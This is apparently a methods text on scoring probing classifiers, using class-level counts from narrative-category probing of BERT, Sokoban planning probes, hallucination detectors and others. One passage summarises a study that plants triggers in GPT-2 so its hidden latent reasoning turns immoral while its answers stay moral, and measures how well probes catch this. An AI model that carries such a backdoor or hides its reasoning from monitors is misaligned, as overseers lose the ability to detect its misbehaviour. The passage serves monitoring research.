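If the test tokens have the same class mix as the text a user will run the probe on, accuracy estimates the probability that the probe will label a token in that text correctly, which the user may well want to know. Macro recall estimates the same probability for a text in which all classes are equally common, and such a text may not exist. Harbecke and colleagues defend micro averages on these grounds for representative test sets, and Opitz advises leaning towards macro scores as the future class mix becomes less certain.

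The choice of overall score can change which model is judged better. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a Russian rain-forecasting model that differed only in the probability threshold for forecasting rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked the two versions differently in 96.5% of comparisons. Accuracy was higher for versions that forecast rain less often, because most of the time it was dry.

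Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy when judges are used to find which of two language models breaks the rules more often. If a judge has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, its counts show the true difference between the models multiplied by $R-F$. This factor is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so A preserves more of the difference. Balanced accuracy is $(1+R-F)/2$, so it ranks the judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, against 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Accuracy does badly in this setting because it favors B, at 90% against 85% for A, and would give 92% to a judge that never flagged anything.

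However, judge A is the worse choice for someone who has to read every flagged response, because two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy may overestimate clinical usefulness for this reason. The fraud detector that was right on 99% of each class has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, even though 91% of its flags are wrong.

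In most probing studies, researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish causes from other words. The share of causes in the chosen text is incidental to that question, so recall on each class, together with the false-positive rate, answers it more directly than accuracy. The share does matter when someone trains a probe to label a large corpus and draws the test tokens at random from that corpus.

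Even then, accuracy treats every error as equally serious, and Hand and colleagues think this is wrong for most problems. The alternative is expected cost, in which the researcher sets a cost $C(c,k)$ for labelling a token of class $c$ as $k$:

$$\text{expected cost}=\sum_c\pi_c\sum_k C(c,k)\,P(\text{label }k\mid\text{true class }c)$$

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that the error rate and the balanced error rate are special cases of expected cost. If every error costs 1, the formula gives the error rate, 0.044 in the example. If an error on class $c$ costs $1/(K\pi_c)$, it gives the balanced error rate, 1 minus macro recall, which is 0.37. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost instead of micro or macro F1 for all classification decisions. For image analysis, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) suggests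 it when classes should count according to their prevalence in the target application and researchers can specify those prevalences in advance.

Probing researchers usually have no costs to put into the formula, but it still makes the assumptions behind the standard scores explicit. Reporting accuracy for the example implies that missing a cause is as bad as missing an "other" token, while reporting macro recall implies that it is 45 times as bad.

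## One token-level study recomputed class by class: narrative categories in BERT

Bei and colleagues' study of *Pride and Prejudice* is a real case to compare with the invented one, because it reports precision, recall, F1 and support for all five classes as well as an overall score. The first result in the abstract is the overall accuracy, which was 94% for a probe on BERT's activations and 47% for a control probe on random numbers. They conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information. The class scores support that conclusion well for characters, less well for times and places, and hardly at all for causes.

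### Data, labels and probe

Bei and colleagues wrote a codebook that defined each narrative category with examples and used it as a prompt for ChatGPT. ChatGPT split the first five chapters into sentences and tokens, dropped most punctuation, and labelled each token "time", "space", "causality", "character" or "others". The researchers then reviewed every token in context and corrected the labels, taking particular care with "others", where mislabelled tokens were most likely to end up. The labels mark local clues such as "yesterday" or "Mr. Bennet", and a pronoun like "he" counts as a character.

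This gave 5,088 tokens: 3,570 "others", 1,177 "character", 179 "time", 137 "space" and 25 "causality". The researchers list several inconsistencies that remained. For example, "into the neighbourhood" is a single "space" token in one place and two separately labelled tokens in another.

The probe is a logistic regression, also called a linear softmax probe, and the researchers tested it on 30% of the tokens. They weighted the classes in training, so an error on a "causality" token counted about 150 times as much as an error on an "others" token.

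### The scores as counts

The first four columns below come from the study, and the last two are reconstructed from them. For example, recall of 0.66 on 41 tokens must mean 27 correct tokens, and precision of 0.53 then means that the probe assigned the label 51 times. The counts for the two large classes are approximate, because more than one count fits the rounded scores.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Support | Correct tokens | Times the probe used the label |
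|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 54 | 43 | 57 |
| space | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 41 | 27 | 51 |
| causality | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| character | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 353 | about 342 | about 350 |
| others | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1,071 | about 1,024 | about 1,057 |
| macro average | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 1,527 | | |

The probe labelled between 1,440 and 1,443 test tokens correctly and made 84 to 87 errors. Each of the three rare classes has fewer than 84 tokens, so the probe could have mislabelled every token in any one of them and still reached 94% accuracy. It could not have mislabelled every token in all three, because together they have 103 tokens, slightly more than the number of errors.

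Those 103 tokens are 6.7% of the test set. If the probe had mislabelled all of them, with its other predictions unchanged, its accuracy would have been a little over 89%. The drop to that figure overstates what the rare classes contribute, because 44 of the probe's 120 uses of the three rare labels were wrong, mostly on tokens of the two large classes. A probe that never used those labels would lose the 76 correct answers but label most of the 44 correctly, giving it an accuracy of up to 92%. This probe is therefore roughly two points more accurate than one that does not recognise time, space or causality at all.

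Macro recall (0.83) and macro F1 (0.78) are better summaries here, but they are sensitive to the "causality" class, which has only 8 tokens. The probe found 6 of them, for a recall of 0.75. One more or one fewer would change that to 0.88 or 0.63 and move macro recall by 2.5 points, and any confidence interval around 6 out of 8 is wide. The abstract reports recall for "causality" and "space" but not precision, which is lower than recall for both classes. Only half of the tokens the probe labeled "causality" belonged to that class.

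### Where the errors go

The probe labelled 19% of "time" tokens (10), 29% of "space" tokens (12) and 25% of "causality" tokens (2) as "others". These were 24 of its 27 errors on the rare classes. Bei and colleagues attribute this "Boundary Leakage" to weak clues in the context, which make the probe fall back on "others".

Errors in the other direction are at least as common. The probe wrongly gave a rare label to 44 tokens. At most 3 of these belonged to a different rare class and at most 12 were characters, so at least 29 were "others" tokens. That is only about 3% of the 1,071 "others" tokens, so it hardly affects their recall of 0.96, but it is the main reason why half the "causality" labels and nearly half the "space" labels are wrong. Heavy class weights would produce this pattern, since they penalize a missed cause far more than a false alarm. However, Bei and colleagues report no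 unweighted probe, so we can't tell how much the weights raised recall or lowered precision.

The researchers suggest that phrases may explain part of the leakage. About 30% of "time" and "space" tokens are phrases of two or more words, compared with about 4% of "character" tokens, and they averaged the activations within each phrase. Their explanation is plausible, but "causality" consists entirely of single words and its leakage is about as high, at 2 tokens in 8.

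The study's clustering result is also easy to misread because one class dominates. The researchers grouped the narrative tokens (everything except "others") into 12 clusters without using the labels, then compared the clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. The index was 0.081, which they took as a sign that the categories overlap heavily in BERT's activations. But 78% of the narrative tokens are characters, and 11 of the 12 clusters consisted mainly of characters. The index is lower when one class is split over many clusters, even if each cluster is pure. If "time", "space" and "causality" each had their own cluster and the characters filled the other nine evenly, no cluster would mix categories, but the index would still be only 0.11. The low value is therefore weak evidence that the categories overlap.

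### Twenty-five causality tokens, seven words

The 25 "causality" tokens are 11 instances of "for", 6 of "therefore", 3 of "because", 2 of "since", and one each of "consequently", "thereby" and "so". The training set contains 17 of them and the test set contains 8.

A probe can do well on such a class by recognising words. "Therefore", "because", "consequently" and "thereby" nearly always introduce a reason or a result, and a list of those four words would find 11 of the 25 tokens (44%) without a neural network. Adding "for" would bring the total to 22 of 25 but produce many false positives. The split does little to prevent this, because if these 25 tokens are randomly divided into 17 for training and 8 for testing, on average about 7 of the 8 test tokens are words that also occur as "causality" in the training set. The test therefore hardly measures whether the probe can recognise a cause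 phrased in a new way.

The word "for" is an interesting case because it is also common outside "causality", so the probe has to use context to separate the two. Bei and colleagues call the probe's ability to do this noteworthy, though not conclusive given the sample size. The evidence is weaker still because grammar could explain the result. In Austen's causal use ("for she will not know him"), "for" is a conjunction, and elsewhere it is mostly a preposition, so a probe could tell them apart using only grammatical information in the activations. The labels for this word are also inconsistent, and a probe would have to reproduce that inconsistency to score perfectly on it. The annotators labelled the "for" in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" as "causality" and the one in "What a fine thing for our girls" as "others", although both are the same construction and neither gives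 a cause.

The study does not establish that BERT encodes causality. A linear probe on BERT's activations found six of the eight causal words, most of which had probably appeared with the same label in training, and wrongly labeled six other words as causal. The researchers also say that, for this class, the probe may be learning patterns tied to particular words. A fair test would need many more causal expressions and would keep some of those words out of training.

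### What the 47% control measures

For the control probe, Bei and colleagues replaced every activation with 768 random numbers of the same variance, kept the real labels, and trained with the same settings. The control reached 47% accuracy. The gap of 47 points looks like the value of the information in BERT, but two labellers that know nothing about the text do better than the control:

| Labeller | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
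|---|---|---|
| Probe on BERT activations | 94% | 0.78 |
| Always answers "others" | 70% | 0.16 |
| Guesses each label as often as it occurs | 55% | 0.20 |
| Control probe on random numbers | 47% | 0.20 |

The control scores below 70% because it too was trained with class weighting. The weights give all five classes the same total influence on the loss, so training doesn't favor "others" when the input contains nothing useful, and the probe spreads its labels across the classes. An unweighted control would probably have scored closer to 70%. The real probe beats 70% by 24 points, compared with 47 points over the weighted control. That is still a large lead, since always answering "others" makes 456 errors and the probe makes fewer than 90. Most of the improvement comes from the 342 or so characters that it labelled correctly.

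This objection does not apply to macro F1. A labeller without information scores between 0.16 and 0.20, whether it always gives the same answer, guesses by frequency, or trains on noise with class weights, while the probe scores 0.78. The probe also scores far higher on individual classes. Its F1 is 0.77 on "time", 0.59 on "space" and 0.60 on "causality", while the control's is at most 0.07 on each. BERT's activations therefore carry information that separates these classes, even the small ones.

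*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) contains an extreme case of the accuracy problem. It studies networks that forecast measurements such as electricity use, where a token is typically a stretch of 16 consecutive values. One probe classified tokens by their dominant frequency band. The most common band covers 85% to 99% of the tokens, depending on the data set, and the probe's accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of that share on all eight data sets. The probe had learned nothing beyond the majority class, and the paper calls the task degenerate. Yet the probe's accuracy was on average 68 percentage points higher than that of a control probe with random labels, because the control had four equally frequent labels and scored 25%.

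The fix is to report the majority-class baseline as well, or to score the control with a measure whose chance level doesn't depend on the class mix. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* reports this baseline alongside its shuffled-label control for every classification task. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, scores its random-label control with balanced accuracy. Across three models, the control averaged 0.48 to 0.49, close to the two-class chance level of 0.50, while the real probes on the same activations peaked at 0.99 or higher.

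### Control tasks and selectivity

The control of Bei and colleagues gives each token new random numbers, so two instances of "therefore" have nothing in common. But BERT's activations for the two are similar, because they retain which word the token is. The comparison shows that the activations contain useful information, but that information might be word identity, which a word list also provides.

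Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this possibility, the random-label experiment that Belinkov describes. They call it a control task: the activations stay real, and every token of a word carries that word's random label, whatever the context. The best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

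$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words.

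Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's two layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe used this information. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. This baseline is much harder to beat than random numbers because the network's output still carries information about which word it was given.

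They also compared the confusion matrices of the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer. The two probes' overall accuracies differ by 0.1 points, but they make different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer was better at separating adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". The linear probe was much better at singular proper nouns, which the other probe often labelled plural if they ended in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co."

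### Scoring a control class by class

Selectivity is normally a difference in overall accuracy, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still defines it that way. It therefore has the weakness of overall accuracy. If the control task has the same class mix as the real one, as in the part-of-speech experiment, selectivity is a weighted sum over classes:

$$\text{selectivity}\approx\sum_c\pi_c\,(R_c^{\text{real}}-R_c^{\text{control}})$$

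In the narrative test set, "causality" has a weight of 8/1,527, so even if the probe had perfect recall on that class and the control had zero, the class would add only half a point to the overall difference. It is more useful to report the difference in recall for each class, along with precision for both probes, so that a control doesn't get credit for recall it achieves by assigning a rare label indiscriminately. Both probes need the same class weights and the same split.

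Random labels also need to be drawn carefully for rare classes. If a control task on the *Pride and Prejudice* tokens gave "causality" to "the", the class would become one of the largest, and if it picked only words that occur once, nothing could be memorised. A matched control avoids both problems by giving the label to seven random words with the same counts as the real ones (11, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1) and repeating this with many different choices. A probe that memorised every training word would find about 85% of the test tokens in the class on average, because that share of them are words that also appear in training. The real probe found 75%. It is uncertain whether a linear probe would get near 85% on the control with 17 examples, but a recall of 0.75 could easily have no selectivity.

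Some researchers remove classes this small. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, track twelve properties through the training of two language models and keep only classes with at least 100 training and 10 test tokens. This cut their noun categories from 26 to 12. The same rule would remove "causality" from the narrative study, along with "space", which has 96 training tokens. The rule prevents meaningless class scores, but the removed classes get no scores at all, and Wang and colleagues still compute selectivity from overall accuracy on the remaining classes.

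In their results, selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties, both concerning a word's position in the grammatical structure of its sentence. Those labels depend mostly on context, so the probe predicted them less accurately than random labels tied to words. A negative value in such a case doesn't mean that the activations lack the property.

The choice of control matters for an ambiguous word like "for". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language because they make a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb. For an ambiguous word, a better control shuffles the real labels among that word's own tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies similar controls to positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict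 which hidden states will work when researchers insert them into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so one control gives each position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels within a position. Shuffling the labels of "for" in the novel would keep the number of causal instances but break their link to context, so any advantage of the real probe over this control would have to come from context.

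One can also change the test set instead of the labels. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) removed test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, since a probe can solve these from memory. Such items made up 90% to 98% of the test items in three part-of-speech data sets and 87% in the CoNLL2003 name data. On a task of dividing sentences into phrases, removing them lowered the accuracy of a linear probe by 12% on BERT and by 25% on a BERT with random weights. The difference between the trained and untrained networks grew on 11 of 17 data sets. In the narrative study, such a filter would remove words like "therefore", if they always carry the same label, and leave "for", which is harder and more informative.

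### The missing part-of-speech baseline

Grammar could explain the scores on the large classes too. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the "character" tokens and proper nouns another 18.9%. A rule that labels every pronoun and proper noun "character" and everything else "others" would find 79% of the "character" tokens. Its accuracy would reach 88% only if no "others" token were a pronoun or proper noun. Some certainly are, so the true figure is lower, but a part-of-speech tagger may still close much of the gap between 70% and 94%. "Space" tokens have a different grammatical profile, with 43.1% prepositions and similar words.

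Bei and colleagues point out that their codebook partly creates this link, because it defines categories by linguistic function, and they leave a part-of-speech baseline to future work. That baseline would be easy to run as a second logistic regression with the same split and weights, using only each token's part of speech as input. Ideally, a third regression would use only the word itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar text-only control, which replaces the hidden states with features built from short character sequences. Scored by class, these baselines would probably remove more of the probe's lead on "character" than on "time", where the parts of speech are more mixed and the same tags also occur in "causality".

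## Results by class in other probing studies

Several other probing studies report scores for single classes or groups of classes, which can help show whether the pattern in the *Pride and Prejudice* data is unusual. The items they label include phrases, squares on a game board, whole questions and generated words. In most of these studies the low-scoring classes have few examples, but in one a low-scoring class makes up half of the test set.

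### Groups of labels in edge probing

*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared four early language models, including ELMo and BERT, using a method called edge probing. The probe gets the activations of one or two marked phrases in a sentence and predicts a label for the phrase, or for the relation between the two. In the task on names, the researchers mark each name and the probe only chooses among 18 types. The probe never gets the words outside names, which make up most of OntoNotes, so the score isn't inflated by a class for words that aren't names.

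The main score is micro F1 for each task. (The "macro average" row in their results is the mean over tasks, not over classes.) The probe estimates the probability of each label separately, so the researchers could also score groups of labels. They did this for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary (the pusher) and John (the one pushed) both fill core roles. Non-core roles add circumstances such as purpose, cause or negation. The baseline is the same kind of probe trained on ELMo's word representations before they include any context.

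| Semantic roles, ELMo | Test items | Baseline without context | Activations with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roles | 56,000 | 74.1 | 90.1 |
| Core roles | 38,000 | 73.6 | 92.6 |
| Non-core roles | 16,000 | 75.4 | 84.1 |

Without context, the probe does about equally well on both groups. Context adds 19 points to the core roles and about 9 to the others. The overall gain of 16 points mostly reflects the core roles, which make up 70% of the two groups. Tenney and colleagues note that core roles are closely tied to grammar, and use the split as part of their argument that these models encode grammar better than meaning. The non-core group pools 21 labels, so a single label such as cause could score well below the group's 84.

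### When one class covers most of the items

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error, to find out whether its activations contain a plan. Each example they classify is one square at one moment of a game. One set of probes predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if the player won't step there again. A second set predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square. The test data contain about 1.6 million examples from 1,000 games.

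Bush and colleagues report macro F1 instead of accuracy because the player ignores most squares for the rest of the game. They compare each probe with a baseline probe that reads the raw board. Both kinds come in two sizes, reading either a single square or the 3×3 patch around it. An appendix lists precision, recall and F1 for every class.

It doesn't list the class shares, but the scores imply them. The number of times a probe uses a label equals the class's support times recall divided by precision, and these numbers must add up to the number of squares. If the four directions are about equally common, "never" covers roughly 80% of squares for the player's movement and 90% for box pushes. Accuracy then follows as the weighted sum of recalls. The results for the 3×3 probes, with the network's third layer as the source of activations, are:

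| Task and input | F1 on "never" | F1 on the directions | Macro F1 | Accuracy (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, raw board | 0.93 | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.46 | 84% |
| Movement, activations | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 96% |
| Box pushes, raw board | 0.97 | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0.52 | 92% |
| Box pushes, activations | 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.94 | 99% |

For movement, the F1 on the directions is between 0.85 and 0.87 in all three layers, so the choice of layer matters little. The choice of score makes a large difference on box pushes, where the probe leads the baseline by 6 points of accuracy but 42 points of macro F1. The baseline, which reads only a small patch of the raw board, is right on 92% of squares but finds only about a third of the squares from which the player will push a box. Accuracy alone could easily lead a reader to overestimate how much of the plan can be read from the raw board.

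The single-square baseline is a more extreme case. For movement, it never predicts up, down or left, and its F1 on "right" is 0.23, yet its accuracy is about 81%. The appendix gives its precision on the three unused directions as 1.0000 and its recall as 0. The software evidently sets precision to 1 for a label that the probe never predicts, while scikit-learn's default is 0, so two papers could report precisions of 1 and 0 for the same behaviour.

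Precision and recall together also show which kinds of errors a probe makes. About 2.6% of all squares are direction squares that the movement probe on activations got wrong, including about 1% that it labelled "never". So in roughly 60% of its errors on direction squares, it chose the wrong direction. This suggests that the activations indicate quite reliably whether the player will use a square and somewhat less reliably from which side. Bush and colleagues similarly explain a different result by suggesting that the network may sometimes "know" it will visit a square without having settled how. The raw-board baseline, in contrast, labels about two-thirds of the direction squares it misses "never", much as the narrative probe labelled most missed times, places and causes "others".

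### Many classes behind one average

The Sokoban probes have five classes, and the four small ones have similar results. Two other studies have more classes, and their results vary more from class to class.

Poliakov and Shvai (2026), in *Probe, Don't Prompt*, study a system that answers questions from a collection of news articles, searching only the outlets that the question mentions. They replaced the language model that identified these outlets (OpenAI's GPT-3.5) with a linear probe on a small model's activations, averaged over the question's tokens. The probe classifies whole questions, each of which may mention several of 49 outlets. The classes are very uneven in size. Of about 4,250 outlet labels in 2,556 questions, TechCrunch accounts for 1,190, while 26 outlets appear fewer than 20 times each and the rarest appears twice.

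Across four small models, the probe's micro F1 is 0.963 to 0.970 and its macro F1 is 0.881 to 0.892. Poliakov and Shvai conclude that the remaining errors are concentrated in the rarest outlets. They don't publish F1 for each outlet, but the averages support that conclusion. The 26 rare outlets have at most 12% of the labels but make up 53% of the macro average. If the other 23 averaged 0.97, the rare ones would have to average about 0.82 to produce a macro F1 of 0.892.

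Their simplest baseline searches the question for each outlet's name as plain text, which works because the name appears word for word in 95.4% of cases. The text search has a micro F1 of 0.957, slightly below the probe's, and a macro F1 of 0.942, which is 5 to 6 points above the probe's. The rare outlets are evidently not hard to recognise, so the probe probably does poorly on them because it has so few examples to learn from. The researchers also chose the layer and decision threshold that gave the highest micro F1, which the rare outlets barely affect.

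A small class can also produce the whole of a lead. The headline score in this study is the share of questions for which the predicted set of outlets is exactly right:

| Questions | Share | Probe | Text search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one correct outlet | 88% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| With no correct outlet | 12% | 93.7% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| All | 100% | 90.9% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

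The probe scores 10 points higher than GPT-3.5 overall but 1 point lower on 88% of the questions. GPT-3.5 named an outlet for all 301 questions that should have had none. Poliakov and Shvai warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-3.5's prompt asked for outlets and was not written to allow the answer "none".

A low macro average can be as uninformative as a high one. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted questions from the CLAMBER benchmark into nine classes, one for well-posed questions and eight for kinds of ill-posed ones, such as questions with an ambiguous word or a missing time or place. Their classifier takes as input seven numbers that describe the geometry of a question's token activations at one layer, such as how far apart the tokens lie and whether they form loops, rather than the activations themselves.

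Its macro F1 is between 37% and 42% on eight language models. For nine classes that is well above chance, and it might suggest a classifier that is mediocre at everything. The recalls are very different from one another:

| True class | Recall across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Conflict with examples given in the prompt | 100% |
| Unclear reference, such as an ambiguous "he" | 90% to 97.5% |
| Word with several meanings | 66% to 81% |
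| Well-posed question | 26.7% to 33.3% |

The classifier also confuses the four classes for missing details (what, when, where and whom) with one another and with other labels, so 27% may not be the lowest recall. If F1 equalled recall for the four classes in the table, the other five would have an average F1 of only about 0.12. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because the classifier also mislabels other examples as the easier classes, which lowers those classes' F1.

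The perfect recall may come from the worked examples included in the prompt for questions in that class. Their presence probably gives the questions' tokens an unusual geometry, whatever the examples contain. Recall is lowest for questions with no defect, because the classifier assigns some defect to about 70% of them. Users would meet this error most often, since most questions people ask are presumably well-posed.

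Jiang and colleagues publish the confusion matrices as percentages of each true class, without the number of examples per class, so readers can see recall but can't calculate precision. Their method averages 39.4% macro F1, 2.8 points higher than a rival probe that uses seven selected neurons (36.6%). Without matrices for the rival, it is unclear which classes account for the gain.

### One-sided errors with equal classes

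When classes are equally large, accuracy equals macro recall, but the score can still conceal a failure on one side.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to reason about social dilemmas in hidden vectors instead of words. Each vector, or latent token, becomes the model's next input, so nobody can read the reasoning. Ramjee also planted two triggers in the model. The first makes the hidden reasoning immoral while the answer stays moral, a state Ramjee calls "armed". If the prompt also contains the second trigger, the answer becomes immoral too.

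The unit is one latent token, at one of six positions. For each position Ramjee trained a linear probe to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with the second trigger only. The test then asked whether the probe could separate armed prompts from ordinary ones, although the model's answers to the two look alike. There were 1,000 prompts of each kind:

| | First latent token | Sixth latent token |
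|---|---|---|
| Armed prompts that the probe caught | 887 | 563 |
| Armed prompts that it missed | 113 | 437 |
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 94 | 83 |
| Accuracy and macro recall | 89.7% | 74.0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Between the first and sixth tokens, misses almost quadruple while false alarms fall slightly. A probe that made 260 errors of each kind would also have 74% accuracy, with a macro F1 of 0.74. But it would miss 26% of the armed prompts, while the sixth-token probe misses 44%, a large difference for someone monitoring a model for hidden misbehaviour. Ramjee attributes the extra misses to the armed model's later latent tokens drifting towards those of ordinary prompts as it prepares a moral answer. The tokens for ordinary prompts don't move, so the drift adds misses but no false alarms.

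The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of accuracies for the same test. The counts above imply 74.0% for the sixth token, while the main results list 58.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The main results also give an AUROC of 0.651, which is the probability that the probe scores a random armed prompt above a random ordinary one. If a higher score always means that a prompt is more likely to be armed, a probe with 74% accuracy on equal classes must have an AUROC of at least 0.74. The lower accuracy is therefore more consistent with the reported AUROC, and the counts may overstate how many armed prompts the probe catches at the sixth token. At the first token, the two accuracies nearly agree (89.4% and 89.7%).

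Error rates can be similar across classes of equal size. Jiang and colleagues also ran a two-class test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions. Recall was 74% to 78% on the clear questions and 79% to 82% on the ambiguous ones.

### Scoring rare hallucinated tokens

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or unsupported. Probes that look for such text token by token usually have a small positive class, the same problem the narrative probe has. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways.

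Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, gave each generated token one of three labels: safe, onset (the first token of a hallucinated passage) or continuation (the rest of it). They leave the safe class out of their results so that it can't inflate them. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses precision, recall and F1 on the hallucinated tokens as the main scores for its two-class detector. The table gives the F1 of Gupta and Buscaldi's simplest probe, a small neural network that labels each token separately, on text from three models. The last column, calculated from the class shares, gives the F1 of labelling every token a continuation.

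| Source of the text | Onset tokens | F1 on onset | Continuation tokens | F1 on continuation | F1 of always answering "continuation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 2.4% | 0.35 | 27% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| TinyLlama | 2.2% | 0.32 | 57% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.22 | 5% | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The highest score, 0.80 on TinyLlama's text, is only 7 points above the trivial labeller's, because continuation is the majority class there. On Mistral's text, an F1 of 0.46 is 36 points above the trivial score. Leaving out the safe class prevents inflated scores only if the safe class is the majority class.

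The fall in onset F1 from 0.35 on SmolLM2's text to 0.22 on Mistral's is also weak evidence about the activations. On Mistral's text, the probe found 26% of the onsets with a precision of 0.19, so it mislabeled about 0.5% of the other tokens as onsets. If onsets were as common there as in SmolLM2's text and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.55 and F1 about 0.35, the same as on SmolLM2's text. This estimate is rough because Mistral's text has only 57 onsets and few continuation tokens, which the probe may mislabel as onsets more often than other tokens.

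Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also behave quite differently. On onsets in SmolLM2's text, the simple probe has a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.39, for an F1 of 0.35. The most elaborate classifier, which passes the activations through a version of BERT and then enforces a valid order of labels, has a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.23, for an F1 of 0.33. On Mistral's text, that classifier used the onset label about 16 times and correctly identified about 4 of the 57 onsets.

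Gupta and Buscaldi also report two scores that don't depend on a decision threshold. One is AUROC. The other is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, which for random guessing equals the class's prevalence. For the simple probe on SmolLM2's text they are:

| Class | AUROC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
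| Onset | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| Continuation | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |

The probe has a higher AUROC on onsets but a higher PR-AUC and F1 on continuations. It ranks a random onset above a random other token 90% of the time, but other tokens outnumber onsets 40 to 1, so its highest-scoring tokens still include many false positives. Its PR-AUC is 14 times the random-guessing baseline for onsets and less than twice the baseline for continuations.

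Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid the imbalance by scoring their linear probe on entities rather than tokens. They train it on tokens, with tenfold weight on those inside names, dates, citations and other entities, because background tokens greatly outnumber them. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. On Llama-3.3-70B, a large open-weight model made by Meta, the probe's AUROC is 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

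This is a reasonable test of whether the activations separate invented entities from real ones. But it leaves out background tokens, so a probe could wrongly flag many of them without changing the 0.87 score, and a user watching the scores token by token would see those errors. The labels are also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the automatic labelling caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

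### Comparing scores across studies

The table lists one result from each study. Where a study has several, it shows the one discussed above.

| Study | Unit | Class mix | Overall score | Scores by class or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenney and colleagues | Pair of phrases | 70% core, 30% non-core roles | Micro F1 0.90 | F1 0.93 core, 0.84 non-core |
| Bush and colleagues | Board square at one moment | About 80% "never" | Macro F1 0.90 | F1 0.99 "never", 0.87 directions |
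| Poliakov and Shvai | Question | 2 to 1,190 questions per outlet | Micro F1 0.97, macro F1 0.89 | None for single outlets |
| Jiang and colleagues | Question | Not given | Macro F1 0.37 to 0.42 | Recall from 27% or lower to 100% |
| Ramjee | Latent token | 50% armed | Accuracy 74% (sixth token) | Recall 56% armed, 92% ordinary |
| Gupta and Buscaldi | Generated token | 71% safe, 27% continuation, 2% onset | None | F1 0.49 continuation, 0.35 onset |
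| Obeso and colleagues | Entity | Background tokens left out | AUROC 0.87 | None |

The scores in a column can't be used to rank the models or the properties, because what counts as an error differs from row to row. If a probe misses a hallucinated name of four tokens, Gupta and Buscaldi count one missed onset and three missed continuations, while Obeso and colleagues count one missed entity. On the Sokoban board, the same square appears again at the next moment of the game, often with the same label, so the 1.6 million squares amount to far fewer than 1.6 million independent tests.

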